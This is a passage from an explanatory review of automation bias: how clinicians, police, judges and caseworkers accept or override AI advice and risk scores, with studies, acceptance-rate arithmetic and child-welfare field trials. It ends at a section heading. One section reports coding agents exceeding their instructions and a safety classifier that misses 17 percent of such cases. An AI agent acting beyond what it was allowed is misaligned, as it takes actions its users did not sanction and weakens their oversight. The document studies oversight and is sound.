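Feedback helps more if people use it to test the model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, on whether doctors would discover from their own patients that an AI classification was meaningless. The participants, who had identified themselves as physicians on an online recruitment platform, treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having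 low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. The physicians treated 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of those labelled low-sensitivity. For every 30 patients with the low-sensitivity label, this meant about ten fewer treatments and five fewer recoveries. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the group labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the other.

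The physicians' own decisions had made the label look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65 percent of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, because more of them got the drug. A physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups to see that the label made no difference. A welfare agency could make the same mistake, because if it investigates high-scoring families more often, it will find more neglect among them even if the score is uninformative.

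The second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this source of error. In both groups, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the drug had no effect. The physicians still treated 78 percent of the highly sensitive patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. Much of the evidence that the drug did not work came from untreated patients. The low-sensitivity group had about 19 of them, of whom about 13 would have recovered without the drug.

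The AI label cannot have caused all of this error. Even without AI, people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients recover, and neither experiment had a comparison group that saw no labels. The label does explain the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, because the patients differed in no other way.

The physicians may have been reasonable to trust the label at first, since they knew nothing about the disease and doctors ordinarily work within classifications that others have tested. Vinas and colleagues concede that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. But deference is easier to defend for the first few patients than for a rating made after 60. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of the system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated.

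### When the software misses something

Most of these experiments gave clinicians a wrong positive recommendation, so they measured commission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that measured omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it.

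The study was small, and the researchers included an unusually large number of AI errors, but the result bears on the common assumption that a reviewer gives a second chance to catch what a model misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a good reviewer would have found 36 of the 40 real cases that the model did not flag. If the absence of a flag reduced detection by the same proportion as in the screening study, the reviewer would find about 20.

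### Good advice that clinicians discounted

Experiments that plant many errors are likely to find too much reliance, because they give people many chances to be misled. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead used the ordinary output of a chest X-ray algorithm trained on about 250,000 images. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed real past cases with the X-ray alone or with the X-ray plus the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers used the combined opinion of five specialists as the right answer.

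The algorithm was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists moved towards the predictions by less than the algorithm's accuracy justified, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. With this under-reliance alone, the AI would still have improved their performance somewhat.

The harm came from the radiologists' second error, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent, and a radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds fourfold, to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The AI detects the same shadow, and its prediction also implies a fourfold increase in the odds. If the AI has found nothing else, the probability is still 50 percent, but a radiologist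 who counts the shadow twice will put it at 80 percent. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight, multiplying the odds by two (the square root of four), will put it at 67 percent, which is closer but still too high.

These errors help explain how radiologists can under-rely on a model on average and still make mistakes by following it. AI assistance improved their diagnoses when the algorithm's predictions were highly certain and worsened them when the predictions were uncertain. It also helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident. A welfare supervisor could double-count evidence in the same way, by reading about a family's earlier referrals and then treating a high score as further evidence, even though the score is based largely on those referrals.

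Radiologists performed better when they had the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not have. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's prediction properly with their own information, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Allegheny County's practice of hiding the score from investigators resembles the second option.

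*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports even lower reliance in a dermatology task for professionals. When their first judgment was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 percent of the time. Non-experts judging art followed good advice 31 percent of the time and resisted bad advice 67 percent of the time. The dermatology participants were therefore less influenced by the AI whether it was right or wrong, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to expertise alone.

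Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians seem to have made little use of good advice from a language model. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without it, but the model scored 92 percent when the researchers used it alone. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or worded their questions badly, but the trial did not measure which.

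### Why the rates differ so much

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 7 percent of the consultations, the lowest headline rate among these experiments. Earlier medical studies that measured the same thing found 6 to 11 percent.

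Jovchevski and colleagues appear to have used this experiment to illustrate strong automation bias, since 28 experts and 20 images make 560 judgments. The 38 changes for the worse are 7 percent of all judgments but 57 percent of the 67 times an expert adopted the AI's estimate. Both figures are correct, but a hospital would probably react to them very differently.

Suppose clinicians judge 100 cases with advice from a model that is wrong about 20 of them. Without advice, they would get 75 percent right, both among the cases the model gets right and among those it gets wrong. Right advice raises their accuracy to 85 percent. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, they would have got 15 right alone, but they switch to the model's answer in six of those and get only nine right. They also give the model's wrong answer in four of the other five cases, which they would have got wrong anyway. The table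 shows what different researchers could report about these clinicians.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Result in the example | Result in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy over all cases | 77% against 75% | Gain of 2 points | Chest X-rays: no average gain |
| Correct judgments overturned, out of all consultations | 6 of 100 | 6% | Pathology: 7% |
| Accuracy lost when advice is wrong | 75% to 45% | 30 points | Respiratory failure: 11 points |
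| Correct judgments abandoned when advice is wrong | 6 of 15 | 40% | Dermatology: 15% |
| Gap between cases with right and wrong advice | 85% against 45% | 40 points | Mammograms: 37 to 60 points |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 | 50% | Nurses and physicians: 50% |

The percentage of all consultations in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgment is low mainly because the model is usually right. If the model were wrong in 40 cases out of 100 instead of 20, the same clinicians would have 12 correct judgments overturned, with no change in their behaviour. A hospital can use this percentage to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular tool. To learn how its staff respond to bad advice, it needs to know how often they abandon a correct judgment when the advice is wrong.

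The measured rate of accepting wrong advice is high partly because it counts clinicians who would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts a resident's answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. In the example, this definition would attribute ten errors to the model when it caused six.

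In the dermatology data, participants' first judgments were right in 51 percent of the cases with misleading advice, and they abandoned about 15 percent of these correct judgments. This implies that accuracy fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, which is consistent with the recorded fall of 7.1. Because the loss depends on initial accuracy as well as on how often people defer, a group that is rarely right at first can lose little accuracy, even if it defers readily.

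Researchers can count overturned judgments only if clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. Committing first could itself make clinicians more careful, although it did not improve physicians' overall accuracy in a 2026 heart-sound trial that Bihorac mentions. Few medical studies report how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen analysed right and wrong advice separately, but only two measured how often participants agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

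None of these counts captures how bad an error is. In the pathology experiment, the experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not increase the number of correct judgments that the AI overturned, but it left the final estimates further from the truth. Researchers can measure such partial shifts with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

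The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while family doctors assessing cancer risk gave an AI about 0.54. In a related analysis, the AI influenced the pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. The weight doesn't measure whether the advice was good, so the same move from 40 to 50 could improve the estimate if the true figure were 58 or make it much worse if the true figure were 41.

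All of these rates also depend on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants over-relied on the AI in 15.6 percent of trials, judged by the original labels on 50 images. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images reduced this to 11.4 percent, and using independent radiologists' readings of the rest reduced it to 7.8 percent. The type of error also depended on how the researchers classified one borderline grade. When they counted it as healthy, participants had accepted false alarms in 247 of 354 over-reliance errors, but when they counted it as disease, participants had accepted missed findings in all 533. Child welfare files are often at least as ambiguous as these images, so an agency that tests its own staff should first have several people agree on the right answers.

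### Conditions that go with acceptance

Of the factors linked to deference, inexperience has the most support. Less experienced clinicians deferred more in the mammogram, aneurysm and pathology experiments. But of the ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of advice, five found that experts followed it less and five found no clear relationship. The type of experience probably matters. The physicians who tested the invented drug had practised for more than ten years on average, but they knew nothing about the disease and behaved much as members of the public had in an earlier version of the experiment. A supervisor with 20 years in child protection may similarly have little basis for questioning a score if that work never taught them which records predict harm.

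In the pathology experiment, experts relied less on the AI if they were confident when working alone, but more if they were confident while using it. If reviewers are asked how sure they are after seeing a model's score, those who deferred to it could therefore report the most confidence.

Using a tool may also weaken the expertise that protects against its errors, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before their centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The tool's introduction was not randomised, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

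The evidence that early correct advice makes people rely more on a model is weaker than it looks. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and Choudhury and colleagues' experiment began with four. Participants in both went on to accept many wrong suggestions, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw errors from the start. The best evidence that order matters is still Nourani and colleagues' experiment outside medicine, in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more.

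*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users also defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Sánchez offers this as a possible reason why AI has helped most in tasks where it marks a spot for a doctor to inspect. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, such marks raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A physician can check a mark by looking at it, but checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Sánchez stresses that no trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, a risk score from 1 to 20 is among the worst outputs to give a reviewer, because it doesn't identify anything specific to inspect.

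A plausible argument can make checking seem unnecessary. The Pakistani trial fits this pattern, but it did not compare the same wrong diagnoses with and without their supporting reasons. Studies of AI explanations come closer to that comparison. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. The wording of advice can matter too. In one study, clinicians agreed more with AI advice that prescribed an action than with a neutral description of the AI's findings. This suggests that people are more likely to agree with Allegheny's "high-risk protocol", which defaults to "screen in", than with the number it replaces.

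## How often officials accept scores: records from systems in use

Unlike an experimenter, an agency using a real tool rarely knows which outputs are wrong, but it can easily measure the acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs that staff leave unchanged. Allegheny's rate of 61 percent is unusually low. In Spain, Catalonia and Poland, officials accepted between 95 and more than 99 percent of outputs.

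### Spain's VioGén

The Spanish interior ministry's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Police have used it since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, consults other sources and fills in a form with 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the woman has recently told him she wants to leave. The software weights the answers, adds them up and converts the total into a risk level.

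*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Spanish algorithm-auditing group Eticas, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form, on which totals ran from 0 to about 68. A total of up to 9.4 meant "negligible" risk, up to 21.9 "low", up to 34.7 "medium", up to 45.3 "high" and anything more "extreme". The designers wanted the lowest level to contain few dangerous cases, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to match the protection police could provide. A "low" rating therefore depended partly on police resources, and an officer could not tell this from the screen.

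The current police protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), sets compulsory measures for each level. The interval for the low level comes from the earlier rules that Eticas describes.

| Level | Main police measures | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Contact by phone or in person, safety advice | 60 days |
| Medium | Interview, occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school | 30 days |
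| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

Officers may raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not capture, but they may not lower it. The same rule applied when Eticas wrote its audit. The rule makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than giving unnecessary protection, but it means that the acceptance rate can't show whether officers notice scores that are too high.

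Officials told the New York Times that police accept the score about 95 percent of the time, according to a 2024 investigation republished by The Star. This figure is probably out of date, because Eticas traces it to a 2014 study and the ministry has revised the form since then. The share of active cases rated negligible risk fell from 68 percent in 2015 to 45 percent in 2021, while the share rated medium risk doubled to 12 percent. The 95 percent figure is also a share of cases, not of officers as Eticas writes at one point, so a few officers could have made most of the changes.

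Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that nobody has systematically studied how police or courts use the tool. At least two features of the system could affect how often officers accept its scores, whatever they think of the software. Officers can complete the form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. An officer who doubts a low rating can therefore ask more questions and enter new answers, and the system will still record an accepted score.

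Raising a woman's risk level also creates work. An officer who moves her from high to extreme commits the force to guarding her around the clock. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer handles more than 100 victims. Some officers may therefore leave a score unchanged even when they believe the woman is in more danger than it suggests.

### Killings and repeat attacks

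The New York Times analysed reports by a Spanish judicial agency, published between 2010 and 2022, that gave the risk levels of 98 women whom partners or former partners later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56 percent, as negligible or low risk. These two levels accounted for 83 percent of active cases in 2024 and 94 percent in 2015, so women rated at medium risk or above were killed at several times the rate of the others. The comparison is rough, since the level of an active case may have changed since the first assessment, and extra protection may have saved some women at the higher levels. But it suggests that the ratings helped distinguish women at higher risk, although most of the women killed were among those who received the least protection.

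The interior ministry objects to judging VioGén by these deaths, because some came more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. It also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. Of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, 247 were later killed by a partner or former partner, or about 3 in 10,000. At that base rate, if a model had the 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity of the earlier example, only about one in 200 of its warnings of a killing would be correct. The ministry declined to disclose the risk levels of all 247 women, which makes its objections harder to assess.

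A killing after a low score is evidence of automation bias only if the officer also had contrary evidence available. Lobna Hemid reported her husband in January 2022, after he had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her low risk, the police accepted the rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they said the police had not interviewed them. The investigation had therefore failed before VioGén produced a score. If the officer relied on the score instead of interviewing them, that was also automation bias.

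A case in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) is closer to the strict definition. In 2018, a psychologist identified as Itziar P. reported threats by her husband, whom she had recorded saying "We will all end up dead and me in jail". The police report rated the risk as low. A judge refused to stop him from seeing their two daughters, partly because of that rating. Seven months later, the husband killed both girls. If the officer and the judge knew of the recordings, each had a specific reason to doubt the rating.

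The 95 percent figure excludes decisions by judges, who receive the score with the police report. In 2016, a judge near Seville denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible-risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Other judges depart from the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women rated negligible or low and sometimes finds no danger to women rated medium or high.

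The government's main evidence for VioGén is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. There is no comparison group, and researchers cited by Eticas argue that creating one by withholding the system from some women would be unethical and illegal. Policing, law and social attitudes also changed over those years. If more women began to report milder violence, that alone could have lowered the share of cases with a repeat attack. VioGén also brought a shared national database, scheduled follow-ups and compulsory protection, which could have reduced attacks even if the scores were mediocre or officers accepted them too readily.

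### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2, which abolished the negligible level. The protocol took effect on 30 June. The ministry explained that the old label seemed to conflict with later events, since some women whom police had officially judged to be at no risk suffered serious attacks. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), police must also enter more information. Under the protocol, they are to check it against several sources and mark as few answers as possible "not known".

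Better information should make the scores more accurate, and an officer may be less willing to accept a rating of "low" than one of "no risk apparent". But the overhaul left the officer's role at the end of the assessment largely unchanged, since the software still assigns the level and the officer has to act to change it.

Spain had 106,992 active gender violence cases in November 2026, of which 1,046, or about 1 percent, were at high or extreme risk (Europa Press, *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). That share is close to the 0.85 percent of 2021. The Interior Ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026). The next government will have to put the protocol into effect.

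### Prisoners, jobseekers and migrants

Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit another violent crime. Its ratings inform decisions on parole and temporary release. Prison staff can change a rating if they justify the change, and according to press reports in 2021, they did so in 3.2 percent of cases.

Poland's job centres had an even higher acceptance rate. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little. Staff could override the computer, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. It attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of having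 to answer to a supervisor. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019, after the country's constitutional court ruled against it.

The Polish explanations suggest that officials accept scores partly to avoid the effort and risk of overriding them, as well as out of trust in the tool. Britain's Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend action in immigration cases, and designed it so that rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting one. Officials had to write an explanation only if they rejected the recommendation, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024. The Home Office said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation, but it has not published an acceptance rate. A high rate would be hard to interpret, because a tired official with no view of the case would save time by agreeing.

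### Claims that doctors signed in batches

Some American health insurers require a doctor to approve a denial that software proposes. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of one such system, Cigna's PxDx. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it, and sent mismatches to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

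Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours on all 300,000. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that the doctors could submit 50 claims at a time without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews happen after patients have received care. Patients have sued in California, alleging that Cigna broke a legal duty to have doctors review claims individually. The average time is stronger evidence of cursory review than any acceptance rate, since nobody can evaluate a medical record in that time.

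UnitedHealth, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a rehabilitation facility. The plaintiffs allege that the model has a 90 percent error rate, based on their claim that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about the other denials, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have the strongest cases. UnitedHealth says it does not use the model to make coverage decisions.

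The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the model predicted. If so, close agreement with the model would largely reflect staff following that instruction. A case manager might think a patient needed another week and still end the stay on the predicted day.

### Permission requests from AI agents

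Software developers make similar decisions when an AI agent asks for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic still worried that users stop reading the requests, so it built a second model to make many of these decisions by blocking actions it classifies as dangerous. When tested on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, this model missed 17 percent.

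People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, which would look like less oversight if only acceptance rates were measured.

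### When 95 percent acceptance is good and when it is bad

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 cases as either high or low risk and gets 950 right. A careful reviewer overrides exactly the 50 wrong ratings, while a careless one overrides 50 at random.

| Decision | Score right | Score wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer accepts | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Careful reviewer overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
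| Careless reviewer accepts | 902 | 48 | 950 |
| Careless reviewer overrides | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Both reviewers accept 95 percent of the scores, but they differ in how many of the 50 wrong scores they accept. The careful reviewer gets every case right, while the careless one gets 904 right, fewer than the tool would have alone.

If q is the share of scores that are right, r the acceptance rate for right scores and w the acceptance rate for wrong ones, the overall rate is

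A = qr + (1 − q)w

Suppose reviewers accept 95 percent of all scores (A) and 95 percent of scores are right (q). If they accept 99 percent of the right scores, they must be accepting 19 percent of the wrong ones. If they accept 97 percent of the right scores, they must be accepting 57 percent of the wrong ones. Most agencies would not notice the two-point difference in acceptance of right scores that separates good review from poor review here.

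An acceptance rate is more informative when it is well above the tool's accuracy. If A is the acceptance rate and q is the share of scores that are right, reviewers must accept at least (A − q)/(1 − q) of the wrong scores, even if they accept every right one. For example, if a tool is right 80 percent of the time and reviewers accept 95 percent of its scores, they accept at least 75 percent of the wrong ones. Staff in Poland overrode 0.58 percent of profiles, so if the profiles were right for 90 percent of people, staff accepted at least 94 percent of the wrong ones. Nobody knows how accurate the profiles were, but they would have had to be almost perfect for such a low override rate to reflect careful review.

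For VioGén, the ministry's figures show that 8 percent of women rated negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated low risk reported further harm. These two levels contained 83 percent of active cases, so in roughly 7 to 12 percent of all cases, a woman rated negligible or low risk reported further harm. Officers raised the level in only about 5 percent of cases, so even if every increase went to a woman who later reported harm, they left some of these scores unchanged. But many of the attacks may have been unforeseeable on the day of the report, in which case leaving the score unchanged was not a mistake.

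Even the acceptance rate for wrong scores overstates automation bias, because reviewers would have reached some of the same wrong conclusions on their own. If w is the acceptance rate and c is the share they would have confirmed anyway, the earlier formula gives a deference rate of (w − c)/(1 − c) for wrong scores. When reviewers accept 84 percent of wrong scores, the deference rate is 80 percent if c is 20 percent, but only 20 percent if misleading files raise c to 80 percent.

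### The records an agency needs

To estimate these quantities, an agency has to keep the original score, including any produced by earlier versions of the form, along with four other records for each case:

- The reviewer's own judgment before seeing the score. This gives an estimate of c, and shows how often people abandon a correct view. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, recommends recording it for VioGén.
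- The time spent on the review, and ideally which documents the reviewer opened. A very short time can rule out real review, as at Cigna, but a long one can't prove that it took place.
- The reasons for accepting a score as well as for overriding it. The most useful reasons cite a fact that the model did not have, because someone else can check it. Reasons that repeat the score's own logic prove little, since most analysts in Anthropic's experiment repeated their agent's arguments as their own.
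- What happened later, in accepted and overridden cases alike.

Outcomes are hard to interpret because the agency's actions affect them. If police guard a woman and nobody attacks her, her extreme-risk rating will look like a false alarm, even though the guard may have kept her safe. An agency can partly avoid this problem by having experienced staff judge a random sample of old files without seeing the scores or outcomes. These staff will sometimes be wrong, but their judgments can show whether the evidence available at the time contradicted the score.

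The sample must be fairly large, because wrong scores may be rare. Estimating how often officials accept wrong scores, to within about 10 percentage points, takes roughly 100 wrong scores, or 2,000 files if 5 percent of scores are wrong. Spanish police had made more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments by January 2025, so the ministry has enough cases. But it has seldom given academics access to the data, and the head of its gender violence research, Juan José López-Ossorio, told the BBC he feared an external audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file.

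## Field trials and natural experiments on risk scores

An acceptance rate shows how often officials agree with a score, but not what they would have decided without it. To learn that, researchers need two groups of real cases that differ only in whether officials could see the score. They can create these groups by randomly choosing which cases include a score. If an agency will not allow that, they look for a natural experiment, in which a technical fault or rule change divides cases in a similar way.

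A field trial usually compares all cases in which officials had access to the score, whether or not they looked at it, with all cases in which they did not have access. Dropping the cases in which nobody looked would bias the comparison, since officials may skip the score when a case seems easy. Keeping those cases dilutes the measured effect. If officials look at the score half the time and access to it reduces some harm by 5 percent overall, the reduction in the cases where they looked is about 10 percent.

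### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran the most informative trial so far, in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. They randomly assigned households to have a risk score available or not, and kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again.

Each morning, teams of about five workers met to decide which of the new reports to investigate. Someone read the caller's account aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family. For one group of households, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest most prominent, while for the other group it showed no score. The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes for 73 percent of the decisions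 for which one was available, and some may have looked without writing it down. Investigators did not receive the score.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which the agency does not control and the model did not use. Among children whose teams had access to the score, later hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower, or about one fewer admission for every 30 children. This difference narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is just within the threshold (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others.

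These results are encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. A simple count of relevant visits fell by 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.10. The most striking figure, a 60 percent drop in the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index, comes from an analysis they had not planned. Reassuringly, a temporary fault kept the team from seeing the scores of 11 percent of the children assigned one, and those children fared about the same as the control group.

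Workers did not get these results by following the score. The county investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated when their teams could see the score. An auditor who checked only how closely decisions matched the scores would have concluded that staff were ignoring them.

The tool changed which children the teams chose at a given score. The two groups were alike at the start, and the county sent no investigator to the families it dismissed. If dismissed children later came to less harm in one group, that group's teams must have been better at recognising who could safely be left alone. Dismissed children came to less harm when the score was available, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this estimate is also only marginally significant. With the tool, investigators recorded injuries in about 11 percent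 of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without it.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, workers more often wrote about siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what the new allegation added. They cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have drawn workers' attention to the history in the same way.

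The findings on race are less certain. When the score was not shown, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, and when it was shown, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in later harm between richer and poorer families, and between ethnic groups, also appeared to shrink. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but the 2026 version attributes that result to a software error and reports that the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

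### The simulation of decisions by score alone

State law did not allow a third group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in one. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent. Each child then fell into one of four categories.

| | Score in the top 30 percent | Score below the top 30 percent |
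|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Assume that dismissal would have done no extra harm |
| Workers dismissed | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the algorithm, because it treats every investigation the score would have cancelled as useless. For the bottom left cell, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm, assuming each time that the reduction was the same for every child. People with the tool did slightly better than this favourable version of automation when the assumed reduction was less than one standard deviation, and about as well when it was more.

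The difference was not statistically significant, so the simulation does not prove that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm alone. But they matched it under assumptions chosen to favor it, so automation probably would not have done much better. This result applies only to this score, and a model that could use the current allegation might perform better. Comparing who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions, and using the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers' decisions did.

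A second calculation helps assess defaults like Allegheny County's, which send the highest-scoring families to investigation unless a supervisor objects. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams dismissed without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a default might have helped them. When teams could see the score, later harm among the children they dismissed with a 20 was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Workers who saw the score and were free to depart from it had apparently already identified most of the children a default would have helped.

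### Morning and afternoon sessions

Haim and Vaithianathan had less control over their comparison. In the western county they studied, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not afternoon ones because of a technical limit. Their data included about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each pairing a child with a referral. They report modest effects, mainly fewer investigations of lower-risk families. These effects faded over time even though teams consulted the tool more often.

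The design is weaker than one would expect from the 6,845 records used in the main estimates. Haim and Vaithianathan could not compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived in December 2021, although the abstract describes this comparison. They explain among their limitations that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the two sessions apart before that date. With all controls included, the main estimates imply that using the tool cut investigations of low- and medium-risk referrals by about nine percentage points, but the evidence that these groups differed from the lowest-risk group is only marginally significant.

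Mornings and afternoons also differed in other ways. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average scores were the same. The mix of schools and hospitals making the referrals also differed. In the raw figures, teams that consulted the score investigated more families than teams that did not, the opposite of the reported effect. The study is therefore better evidence that the tool had no large effect than that it had a small benefit.

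A separate test in the same paper doesn't depend on the time of day. The screen coloured each score by category, so two families with almost identical predictions could have scores in different colours. Crossing the boundary from orange ("high") to red ("very high") made an investigation more likely. Most of the other boundaries had no effect, and crossing one unexpectedly made an investigation less likely, so the orange-to-red result could be partly luck.

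### When Allegheny's screen showed the wrong score

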